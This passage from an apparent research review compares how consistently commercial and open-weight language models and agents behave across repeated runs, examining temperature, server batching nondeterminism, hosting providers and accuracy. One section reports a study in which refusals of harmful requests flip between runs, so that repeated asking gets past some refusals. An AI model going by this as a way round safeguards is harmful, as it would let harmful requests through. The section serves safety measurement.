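Only the same-task figures bear on repeat consistency. Both Claude agents scored above all three Llama agents, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two groups don't overlap. GPT-4o scored 0.897, but only four of its tasks had enough runs, and Banerjee and Raichura advise against interpreting that figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.243 lower than the older Claude version, so the newer model was much less consistent by this measure. That gap is about as large as the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Llama agents.

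Similarity across all tasks shows whether an agent works in the same style on different problems. The gap is far wider here than on repeated attempts, but an agent may have good reasons to treat different problems differently. The gap also depends on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 original numbers, put on a common scale, instead of the SHAP contributions, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54 and the commercial ones no longer stood out. They ran this check only on similarity across tasks, so the gap on repeated attempts may or may not shrink in the same way.

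They also caution that all the Llama agents used one scaffold, SWE-agent, whose tools and instructions could have shaped their behavior. When Khanal and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5 a notepad for its observations, its average partial-credit score on longer tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The change in scaffold alone caused that drop, although the score measures success rather than consistency.

The classifier is also fairly weak. Given one successful and one failed run, it rates the successful one higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It learned from all six agents together, so its contributions may partly reflect which agent produced a run. Banerjee and Raichura did not test different temperatures, so some of the variation could come from sampling.

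Comparing attempts at the same task holds difficulty fixed within each comparison, but the agents' averages still aren't fully comparable. The number of repeated tasks ranged from 60 for each Claude agent to 261 for Llama 8B, and those tasks may have differed in difficulty. The study is good evidence that these Claude agents behaved more consistently than these Llama agents. It can't show that open weights were the reason, because the models also differed in capability and size.

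### Nineteen models with the same scaffold

APIFlow-Bench removes several of these differences. Wan and colleagues at Postman, which makes API tools, ran 19 models five times on each of the same 467 tasks, using the same scaffold and a temperature of 1. In one task, a nightly data transfer fails because an access token has expired. The agent has to find out how to renew the token, fetch the latest reading and return its value and reference number.

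Nine of the models have open weights and ten are closed. The researchers count Alibaba's two Qwen "plus" models as closed, although the benchmark's announcement labelled one of them open-weight. The two groups are mixed together in the ranking by average success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, at 89.0%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash at 88.4%. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, at 87.9%, came just ahead of GPT-5.5. The open-weight models averaged 85.8% and the closed models 84.7%, or 86.5% without GPT-5.4 mini, by far the weakest model in the test.

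The models differed much more in how reliably they succeeded than in whether they could succeed at all. Their pass@5, the share of tasks completed at least once in five runs, ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, a spread of about 7 points. Their pass^5, the share completed in all five runs, ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%, a spread of about 44 points. The researchers estimate that chance alone would spread the pass^5 scores of 19 equally good models over about 7 points.

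The drop from a model's average success rate to its pass^5, the share of tasks it completes in all five runs, measures how much of its success it can't repeat. For the frontier models, this drop was between 1.8 and 3.8 points. Their successes cluster in particular tasks, as GPT-4o's did in τ-bench. A model that averages 88% with a 3-point drop completes 85% of tasks in all five runs, compared with 53% if it were equally likely to succeed at every task.

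GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, had the largest drop, 26.3 points, and completed 68.5% of runs on average. Every model had a pass@5 of at least 85.4%, so GPT-5.4 mini must have had both successes and failures on at least 43% of the tasks. GPT-5 mini, another small closed model, had a drop of 14.6 points. An operator who chose either one because it was a commercial model from a leading company would have had a much less steady agent than the company's flagship would have provided.

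DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest pass@5, completing 92.3% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but its drop was middling. Its average success rate was about the same as Claude Opus 4.8's, but it repeated its successes less consistently than the frontier tier did. This is some evidence that models of similar average ability differ in stability, though the gap is much smaller than the one between Claude and Llama in the coding study.

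The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 matters most when an agent can't safely try again. An operator can have an agent write a report five times and keep the best version, if someone can tell which is best. An agent that issues refunds or deletes records may do damage when it fails, and trying again may not undo it.

Every model ran with the same scaffold, tasks and temperature, so these factors can't directly explain the differences, but the models still varied in size, capability and how they were served. The researchers chose models partly because their hosting services were stable, so the test may not represent open-weight models on less dependable hosts. One of the model families tested had also generated the tasks and helped check that they were solvable, which could have given it an advantage.

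### Large differences among commercial models

Even among commercial models, some agents vary more than twice as much as others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five commercial models five times each on 50 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. They used the same scaffold and settings throughout and sorted every result into pass, partial or fail. Results changed category between runs on 18% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the other three models in between.

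As an agent annotating genetic variants for clinical use, GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score on its original run. In five further runs, it got a perfect score three times and zero twice. On a task about pricing stock options, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a perfect score every time.

Sediqin and colleagues later tested three newer models on the same 50 tasks. They also analysed runs on Terminal-Bench, where agents attempt tasks through a computer's command line and either pass or fail.

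| Model | Tasks with mixed results, Agents' Last Exam | Tasks with mixed results, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 36% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% | |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28% | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 27% |
| Grok 4.7 | 40% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 42% |

Three of the models appear in both tests, and their order is reversed between them. GPT-5.6 Sol was the steadiest on Agents' Last Exam and shared last place on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 5.5 was the least steady of the three on Agents' Last Exam and the steadiest on Terminal-Bench. The Terminal-Bench runs came from a public leaderboard, where each entrant chooses its own scaffold and settings, so the reversal could reflect those choices as well as the tasks. Chance could also explain part of it, since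 each model was tested on only 50 or 66 tasks.

The measurements themselves are not very repeatable. In a separate round of runs on 87 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had mixed results on 25% of them, which is 21 points lower than in the main comparison. Both rounds used the same configuration, and the 50 tasks in the main comparison were drawn at random from those 87, stratified by difficulty and original result. The 21-point difference is most of the 28-point range between the five original models, so a single round of five runs gives a buyer weak grounds for ranking agents.

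In the round of 87 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Someone who ran each task only once could not have known which successes were repeatable.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on 100 programming tasks, again with five runs per task. Practising engineers wrote the tasks as requests for changes to real software, and the grading gives partial credit on a scale that can be read as 0 to 100. For each task, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of a model's scores, which is roughly how far a typical run falls from the model's average on that task.

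| Model | Average score | Average deviation within a task | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit every time | Median steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 7.3 | 36 | 15 | 33 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | 10.1 | 4 | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | 10.9 | 5 | 0 | 137 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | 11.0 | 9 | 1 | 166 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | 13.0 | 9 | 0 | 160 |
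| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 13.6 | 47 | 9 | 160 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 16.9 | 25 | 1 | 127 |

GPT-6 Astra's scores varied about half as much as Claude Opus 5.5's across repeated attempts at the same task, although their average scores were not statistically distinguishable. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on more tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, but earned it on every attempt on fewer tasks. The better choice depends on whether the user can check several attempts or needs the first one to be right. Both are commercial frontier models with similar average scores, so neither average ability nor being commercial rather than open-weight explains the difference in consistency.

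The number of steps might explain why some models were steadier than others. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps per run and Claude Opus 5.5 took 160, which gave its runs many more chances to diverge. The two models with the fewest steps were also the two steadiest. But among the five models that took more than 100 steps, there was no clear pattern between step count and steadiness. The tools may also have affected the results, because each model had those that its own provider's interface supports. The researchers excluded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output length, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the table may understate how much those two models vary.

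DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a newer version of the open-weight model that did well in APIFlow-Bench, varied slightly less than Claude Opus 5.5 but more than GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is hard to interpret because its average score was about half of theirs, and a model's success rate affects how much its results can vary.

Claude Fable 5.1's results varied the most between runs of the same task, but its average over all 100 tasks changed less between runs than any other model's, because good runs on some tasks offset bad runs on others. A stable leaderboard position therefore doesn't guarantee that a customer with one task will get stable results.

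Newer commercial models have not reliably become steadier either. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose steadily, but outcome consistency (the score C defined earlier) stayed low, and the latest models did not reliably improve it on both tests.

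This looks less favourable than the frontier models' small drops in APIFlow-Bench, but the tasks were different. APIFlow-Bench uses a simulated server that responds in a fixed way, whereas an agent working on GAIA may find different web pages in each run. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier. Their test included no open-weight models, so it can't measure a stability gap between commercial and open-weight models, but it shows that choosing a recent commercial model is not enough to get a consistent agent.

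### Large differences among open-weight models

The results of Khanal and colleagues show how much an "open-weight" average depends on which models it includes. They gave ten models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and ran each task three times with each of two scaffolds. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to finish them, from under five minutes to more than two hours.

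With the standard scaffold, MiniMax M2.5 succeeded in 83% of runs on the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5 in 80% each, Llama 3.3 70B in 55%, and Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 8B in 8% each. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, 95%, but fell to 67% on the longest, a drop that a test with only short tasks would not have shown.

Khanal and colleagues expect that commercial frontier models would do better, but all ten models they tested have open weights. The high scores of the leading three therefore don't mean that open-weight agents are more reliable than commercial ones. Their results do show that Llama models are poor representatives of the best open-weight agents. On programming tasks that would take a person more than half an hour, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 12% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in less than 1%, while Kimi K2.5 succeeded in 82%. The only open-weight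 models Banerjee and Raichura tested were Llama models, so comparing Claude with Kimi K2.5 might have given quite a different result.

These success rates are averages, and a model with a high average can still get different results when it repeats the same task. Khanal and colleagues also report a "variance amplification factor", which compares how much success rates differ among longer tasks with how much they differ among shorter ones. Because it compares different tasks, it doesn't measure repeat consistency. The four most successful models had the highest factors, between 2.37 and 2.60, and the researchers take a high factor as a sign of capability.

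A model that got the same result every time it repeated a task could have the same factor. If such a model passes a share p of tasks and fails the rest, the variance between tasks is p(1 − p). GLM-4.5 Air succeeded in 90.7% of runs on shorter tasks and 72.7% on longer ones. Using those rates for p gives variances of 0.084 and 0.198 and a ratio of 2.35, almost exactly the reported 2.37. The factor therefore adds little to the success rates and can't be used to distinguish a steady model from an erratic one.

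Hosting problems, rather than the models' choices, caused some failures in the study. In a trial run, three models on free hosting plans reached their daily request limits after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which made them look up to 15% more successful than they were. Two Llama 4 models returned errors because their only host had no capacity. The researchers replaced all five, mostly with paid services or models that several companies host. An operator who kept such a host could see the same agent succeed one day and fail the next, even if the model's decision-making hadn't changed.

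## How much of the variation comes from sampling settings and servers?

Random sampling causes many of the flips in single decisions, and a temperature of zero prevents those. Some flips remain because a server can compute slightly different probabilities for identical requests. For agents, most of the unreliability has remained even after researchers removed both kinds of randomness. Researchers often run commercial and open-weight models with different settings or on different kinds of server, which can create or hide a difference in consistency between them.

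### Why identical requests can differ at temperature zero

A computer rounds after each addition, so the total of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model computes its scores by adding up thousands of products, commonly in a 16-bit number format called BF16 that keeps fewer than three significant digits.

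Researchers have disagreed about why the order changes between identical requests. Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which work on many parts of a calculation at once. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order to the timing of these parallel threads. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, disputes this, noting that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time.

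The lab's explanation is batching. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The batch's size depends on traffic, and the GPU's programs, called kernels, organise their sums differently for different sizes. In a large batch, each processor core can complete whole sums alone. In a small one, some cores would otherwise be idle, so a kernel may split one sum among several cores and then add up the parts. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at quiet and busy times. A server is *batch-invariant* if it computes the same result for a request regardless of what else is in the batch.

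When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in their scores can change which one the model picks. Yuan and colleagues ran the same question twice at temperature zero. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model therefore wrote a different word in each run, and the rest of each answer built on different text.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

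Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are correct. The 80 texts are therefore not 80 different decisions, and a short verdict would probably have varied much less than these 1,000-token answers. The test still isolates the server as the cause, because only the kernels changed while the model, prompt and temperature stayed the same.

Batch invariance makes a server slower. In the lab's speed test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, put the loss of throughput at about a third. They also note that hosted services don't guarantee identical output, and that Anthropic's documentation warns of varying results at temperature zero. An organisation that runs open weights on its own server can accept the slower speed to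 get exact repetition, but a customer of a hosted service usually doesn't have that option.

More precise arithmetic also reduces the variation. Yuan and colleagues ran a small open-weight reasoning model on 500 mathematics problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, a 16-bit format, the model's text diverged between combinations on more than 90% of the problems. In a 32-bit format, it diverged on 2.2%, but this format doubles the memory and time needed. Storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32 kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version.

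*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists causes of variation besides server traffic, including different GPU models, driver versions and library updates. A provider that replaces its hardware or updates its software could therefore change some answers without changing the model.

### Which decisions are vulnerable to server noise

Server noise has the most effect on probabilities in the middle of the range. If a model chooses between two tokens at temperature 1, the probability of one of them is

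p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d is the difference between their scores. If noise changes d by a small amount δ, p changes by about p(1 − p)δ. For δ = 0.1, that is 2.5 percentage points at p = 0.5 and 1.6 points at p = 0.8, but only 0.1 points at p = 0.99.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in practice in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU, repeating each set-up 50 times with different questions in the rest of the batch. Token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 percentage points.

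The amount of noise was similar for all four models and all four GPUs. It was also similar across four versions of Gemma 3 with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters, so model size made little difference to it. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in how consistently they answer at temperature zero because of the probabilities they assign and the length of their answers. Noise rarely changes a verdict that the model gives a probability of 99%, and shorter answers have fewer near-ties before the verdict. The experiment covered only open-weight models that fit on one GPU, so the noise may differ in a commercial flagship model that runs on many GPUs.

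Using smaller batches does not reliably reduce variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation as batches grew from 2 to 16 requests, but Yuan and colleagues found more with batches of 8 than with batches of 32.

Fu and colleagues expect server noise to affect text at higher temperatures too, but it should have little effect on how often repeated runs agree on a one-token decision. Suppose a model picks option A 70% of the time on average, and noise moves that probability between 65% and 75% from run to run. If the noise in each run is independent, two runs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, the same as without noise.

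### How much temperature adds

Atil and colleagues made the best-known early measurements at temperature zero. The models they tested are now old, but the results show how much servers can matter. They measured the share of questions that got the same answer in all ten runs. When the prompt included worked examples, the average share over the eight tasks was 84% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 81% for GPT-4o, 77% for Llama 3 8B, 76% for Llama 3 70B and 49% for Mixtral-8x7B. The two commercial models were steadier than all three open-weight ones, but only slightly steadier than the Llama models.

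The researchers tested all five models on hosted services they didn't control. The hosted copy of Llama 3 8B changed its answer at least once on 78% of the college mathematics questions. When they also ran the same weights on their own GPUs, without the usual speed optimisations, the output was the same every time. The hosted copy's instability therefore came largely from how it was served.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much more often decisions flip as the temperature rises. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose five labels were not all the same.

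| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |

Averaged over the four models, the flip rate was 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero cut the rate by about four-fifths for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only about a third for Qwen 3 8B.

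Some of these flips came from the judge, which ran at temperature 1. Larsen checked the requests for which all five replies at temperature zero were identical, and found that the judge still gave them mixed labels for 1 of 643 Llama requests and 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 requests. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it alone would have caused about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero, but only one or two of Llama's 45 or so. This estimate is rough, because replies that differ may also be harder to label, but it suggests that Llama's rise from 5.1% to 23.6% is mostly real and that Qwen 2.5's figure at temperature zero is too high.

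The measured variation also depends on how a decision is defined. Over all 20 runs at the four temperatures, the models' labels changed on 24.9% of requests on average. That figure falls to 11.4% if partial help counts as a refusal and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance.

Most of the unstable decisions were borderline. In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 16 of 20 replies had the same label for 89% of the requests related to copyright. This was true of none of the 15 requests about self-harm. The instability lets users get past some refusals by asking again. For requests that a model complied with at least once, two attempts would typically be enough to get a compliant reply.

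Studies that report only average scores can make temperature look unimportant. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) used DeepSeek V3.2 to mark physics answers. When the model had no reference solution, its average fractional error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. It found that average scores hardly changed across 11 temperatures and concluded that temperature has little effect on the variance of outcomes.

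A stable average error doesn't show that individual marks are stable. Suppose two students both deserve 7 marks. If a model gives them 6 and 8 in one run and 8 and 6 in the next, its average error is 1 mark both times, although both students' marks have changed. On this evidence, a university that cares about the average can reasonably ignore temperature, but it would not be reasonable for a student who might appeal against a mark to do so.

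Setting the temperature to zero can also hide how uncertain a model is. A model that gives a 55% probability to denying a loan will deny it almost every time at zero. Didenko and colleagues cite Miller's related warning that lowering the temperature can bias the average result.

### Reasoning models

Many reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, don't let the user set the temperature to zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which had language models take a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family don't support the temperature setting, and a direct request that includes it returns an error. The study used a gateway, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and the gateway dropped the setting without warning. A researcher who requests temperature zero for every model through such a gateway may therefore get it from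 DeepSeek, or from Claude with reasoning turned off, but not from GPT-5.

*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) had the same problem. It adjusted the temperature of Qwen 3 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, but had to adjust the amount of reasoning instead for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

Server noise is also more likely to change the text when the reasoning is long. Suppose noise reverses a near-tie at one token in 10,000. A 200-token answer would diverge about 2% of the time, and a 10,000-token reasoning chain about 63% of the time. Yuan and colleagues point out that a small early difference can grow into a different line of reasoning and change the final answer.

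One study compared a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size that doesn't reason at length. It tested both at temperature zero on 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9.15 percentage points for the reasoning model, or nearly three problems, and 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The length of the reasoning model's answers varied by about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

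The difference nearly disappeared on the larger set of 500 problems, where the standard deviations were 1.04 and 0.83 points, even though the reasoning model's text diverged on more than 90% of the problems. Either most of the diverging reasoning led to the same answer, or changes from right to wrong answers and from wrong to right cancelled out. Both models have open weights and about 7 billion parameters, so neither the availability of their weights nor their size explains the differences between them.

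### Agents without sampling randomness

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* tested how much of an agent's unreliability disappears when its randomness is removed. Three small open-weight models attempted each desktop task three times. The researchers compared normal sampling with temperature zero on a batch-invariant server. In a third condition, they also gave the agent a written plan to follow in every run, so that it couldn't choose a new strategy each time. Each cell of the table gives the average success rate, followed by the share of tasks completed in all three runs.

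| Model | Normal sampling | No sampling randomness | No sampling randomness, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 32.9%, 22.2% | 29.3%, 16.6% | 31.3%, 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6%, 12.5% | 25.9%, 18.0% | 26.2%, 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 25.3%, 15.2% | 29.0%, 20.5% | 26.4%, 16.9% |

With normal sampling, the share of tasks completed in all three runs was 10.3 percentage points below the success rate, averaged over the models. The gap was 9.7 points without sampling randomness and 8.8 points when the plan was also fixed. By this measure, about 85% of the unreliability remained with both changes.

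Removing randomness also reduced the average number of tasks Qwen completed and the number it completed in all three runs, possibly because a model that always takes its most likely action will repeat a bad one. OpenCUA and UI-TARS improved on both measures.

A batch-invariant server at temperature zero gives the same output for the same input, so the remaining differences probably arose because the agents saw different things. For example, a window might open slightly later in one run and change the screenshot the model receives. In a separate test, the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop for three stronger models. The share of tasks completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 45.4% to 41.6% for GPT-5. It barely changed for the open-weight Kimi K2.5, which started at 35.7%. An agent may therefore be unreliable when its surroundings change,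 even if its model always gives the same output for the same input.

### One model name, different servers

The same open-weight model can perform quite differently depending on who hosts it. In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam 32 times at each of several hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports median scores of 93.3% at six hosts, 86.7% at Groq, 83.3% at Amazon, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models.

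Azure's low score came from outdated server software, which used a medium level of reasoning even though the testers had requested a high one. Microsoft fixed the problem, and by 20 August Azure and Groq had both reached 93.3%, while Amazon was at 80.0% and Google's service, a new entry, was at 83.3%.

These scores measure accuracy, and a badly configured host could still repeat its answers perfectly. The differences between hosts would make decisions flip if a company moved to another host or used a gateway that spread its requests over several. They also make it risky to judge an open-weight model by its results on a single host.

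People who run open-weight models on their own machines often use a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Willison finds the effect hard to predict. *Unjamming Deferrals* reports that serving precision changed its scores considerably more than temperature did. A quantised copy is in effect a slightly different model, so it may be more or less consistent than the original.

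Commercial models have fewer hosts, but they can change under the same name. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, killing one person to save five. The model answered yes in 30.3% of 1,000 runs on 5 March 2026, and in 14% of 100 runs on 14 March. The prompt, the settings and the model version reported by OpenAI's service were the same both times. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand such comparisons.

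An earlier study found 41.5% with the same version and prompt. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other serving software, but he couldn't check because he hadn't recorded OpenAI's server configuration identifier. Many of the answers were refusals or discussions without a clear verdict, which fits a change in filtering.

The rates were stable within each session, so running all the repeats of a consistency test in one afternoon would not have revealed the shift. Most of the studies comparing commercial and open-weight models don't spread their runs over time to look for one. A customer can fix the model version but not the software around it, while an organisation that runs open weights itself can keep both unchanged.

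### Which published gaps used unequal settings

Even a moderate difference in temperature can look like a difference between models. If a model makes a decision in one token and splits 70 to 30 between two options at temperature 1, two runs will agree 58% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises that to 65%. The table compares the settings used for some of the results in the previous two sections and in the computer-use study.

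| Comparison | Result | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| App recommendations | Large gap in favour of models on developers' services | Each model's default |
| Moral dilemmas (Liu and colleagues) | Large gap in favour of commercial models | 0.95 or 0.9 |
| Two-option verdicts (Biskupski and Kleber) | No gap, or slightly in favour of open-weight models | 0 for all |
| Chains of API tasks (APIFlow-Bench) | Average success rates of the two groups overlap | 1 for all |
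| Computer use | Claude and GPT-5 steadier than Kimi K2.5 | 1 for GPT-5, and 0.7 for others unless their service required another value |

The two comparisons with equal temperatures found little or no difference between the groups. The app study found a large gap, but its settings may have differed between the groups. Settings could plausibly explain part of that gap, although the study also compared large hosted models with small local ones. Settings probably don't explain the gap in moral dilemmas.

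Unequal sampling settings in the computer-use study may have hidden part of the gap in consistency between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 ran at temperature 1, which would normally make its results vary more between runs. Even so, the share of tasks it completed in all three runs was 79% of its average success rate, compared with 70% for Kimi K2.5 and 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Equal temperatures don't guarantee equal conditions. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of how agents use tools, set every model to temperature zero, but it reached the commercial models through their providers' services and ran the open-weight models on rented GPUs with its own server software. It also fixed the random seed, which determines the sequence of random draws, where the provider allowed it. Anthropic didn't allow it. According to the paper, hardware differences affected only speed. That isn't true in general,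 because Yuan and colleagues found that changing the type or number of GPUs was enough to change their models' answers.

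## How much of the gap is a difference in accuracy?

Part of the stability gap comes from accuracy. A model that nearly always succeeds can't vary much, so a commercial frontier model would look steadier than a weaker open-weight model even if openness made no difference. But a model that is usually wrong can also be very steady, and of two models that are right equally often, one can vary twice as much as the other. When a commercial and an open-weight model had similar accuracy, the gap was mostly small, and the commercial model was not always the steadier one. On moral dilemmas, where accuracy plays little part, a gap remained.

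### Why accuracy alone produces a gap

Suppose a model is right on an item with probability p, and each run scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of the score is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. Two independent runs get different scores with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 48% for p = 0.6 and 9.5% for p = 0.95.

Under the no-flip formula given earlier, a model that is right 95% of the time on an item has a 0.77 probability of giving the same result in all five runs. A model that is right 60% of the time has a probability of 0.09. A researcher who compared these two models would find a large stability gap caused entirely by their difference in accuracy.

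This calculation describes one item. Across a whole test, a model's chance of success differs from item to item, and the average variance is

average variance within items = a(1 − a) − variance of p between items

where a is the model's overall accuracy. If a model has a 60% chance on every item, p doesn't vary between items and the average variance is 0.24. Another model might always solve the same 60% of items and always fail the rest. Its variance between items is also 0.24, which leaves nothing within items. Both models are 60% accurate, but the second gets the same result in every run.

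Rabanser and colleagues use this example to explain why they measure consistency separately from accuracy, since predictable failures are easier to manage. They also consider the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of a model with 100% accuracy, but say current agents are far from that on realistic tasks.

Accuracy therefore limits how much a model's results can vary between right and wrong, but it doesn't determine how much they do. The limit is the same for a model that is right 10% of the time as for one that is right 90% of the time. The weaker model's decisions can still vary more if there are many wrong answers to choose from.

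### Sixteen models on the same programming problems

The programming study by Zhou and colleagues shows how far real models stay below this limit. The researchers used the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, to reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers in training. Each model wrote five programs per problem with a detailed prompt and five with a minimal one, and the website's tests determined whether each program passed.

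Across the 32 combinations of model and prompt, the share of runs that passed correlated at 0.985 with the share of problems solved in all five runs. Both shares count successes, so the correlation doesn't show that accurate models are steadier. A model that failed every time would score zero on both despite being perfectly steady. The difference between the two shares ranged from 2.4 points for Qwen-Turbo to 17.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

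Zhou and colleagues also report each model's average variance within problems. Doubling it gives the share of pairs of runs in which one program passed and the other failed. The table shows this share for six of the models when given the detailed prompt, and the highest share possible at each model's pass rate.

| Model | Weights | Runs passed | Solved in all five runs | Pairs with different results | Highest possible |
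|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 86.2% | 75% | 6.7% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 84.2% | 74% | 7.5% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 53.8% | 36% | 14.1% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 52.8% | 43% | 6.7% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 48.4% | 36% | 11.0% | 50% |
| Qwen-Turbo | Closed | 34.4% | 32% | 1.8% | 45% |

Accuracy could account for the whole difference between the two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied about twice as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the maximum variation possible at its pass rate was also about twice as high, so each model showed about 28% of its maximum. Accuracy can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied half as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, because their pass rates were almost the same. The three models with the lowest pass rates of all 16 (Qwen-Max, Qwen-Turbo and Claude Haiku 4.5) also had the three lowest variances, mainly because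 they kept failing the same problems.

The two DeepSeek models show no clear disadvantage from open weights. DeepSeek-R1 was about as consistent as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was between two commercial models of similar accuracy in consistency. The comparisons roughly control for accuracy, and also for sampling settings because all five models ran at the same temperature on hosted services. They don't control for model size or server software.

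Zhou and colleagues adjusted for accuracy themselves by fitting a straight line to predict the difference between a model's pass rate and its all-five rate. DeepSeek-R1's difference was 4.4 points smaller than predicted. The straight line probably exaggerates this advantage, because the difference should shrink again as accuracy approaches 100%, so the line predicts too large a difference for the most accurate models. DeepSeek-R1's difference was only 1.0 point smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro's with the detailed prompt and 2.4 points smaller with the minimal one.

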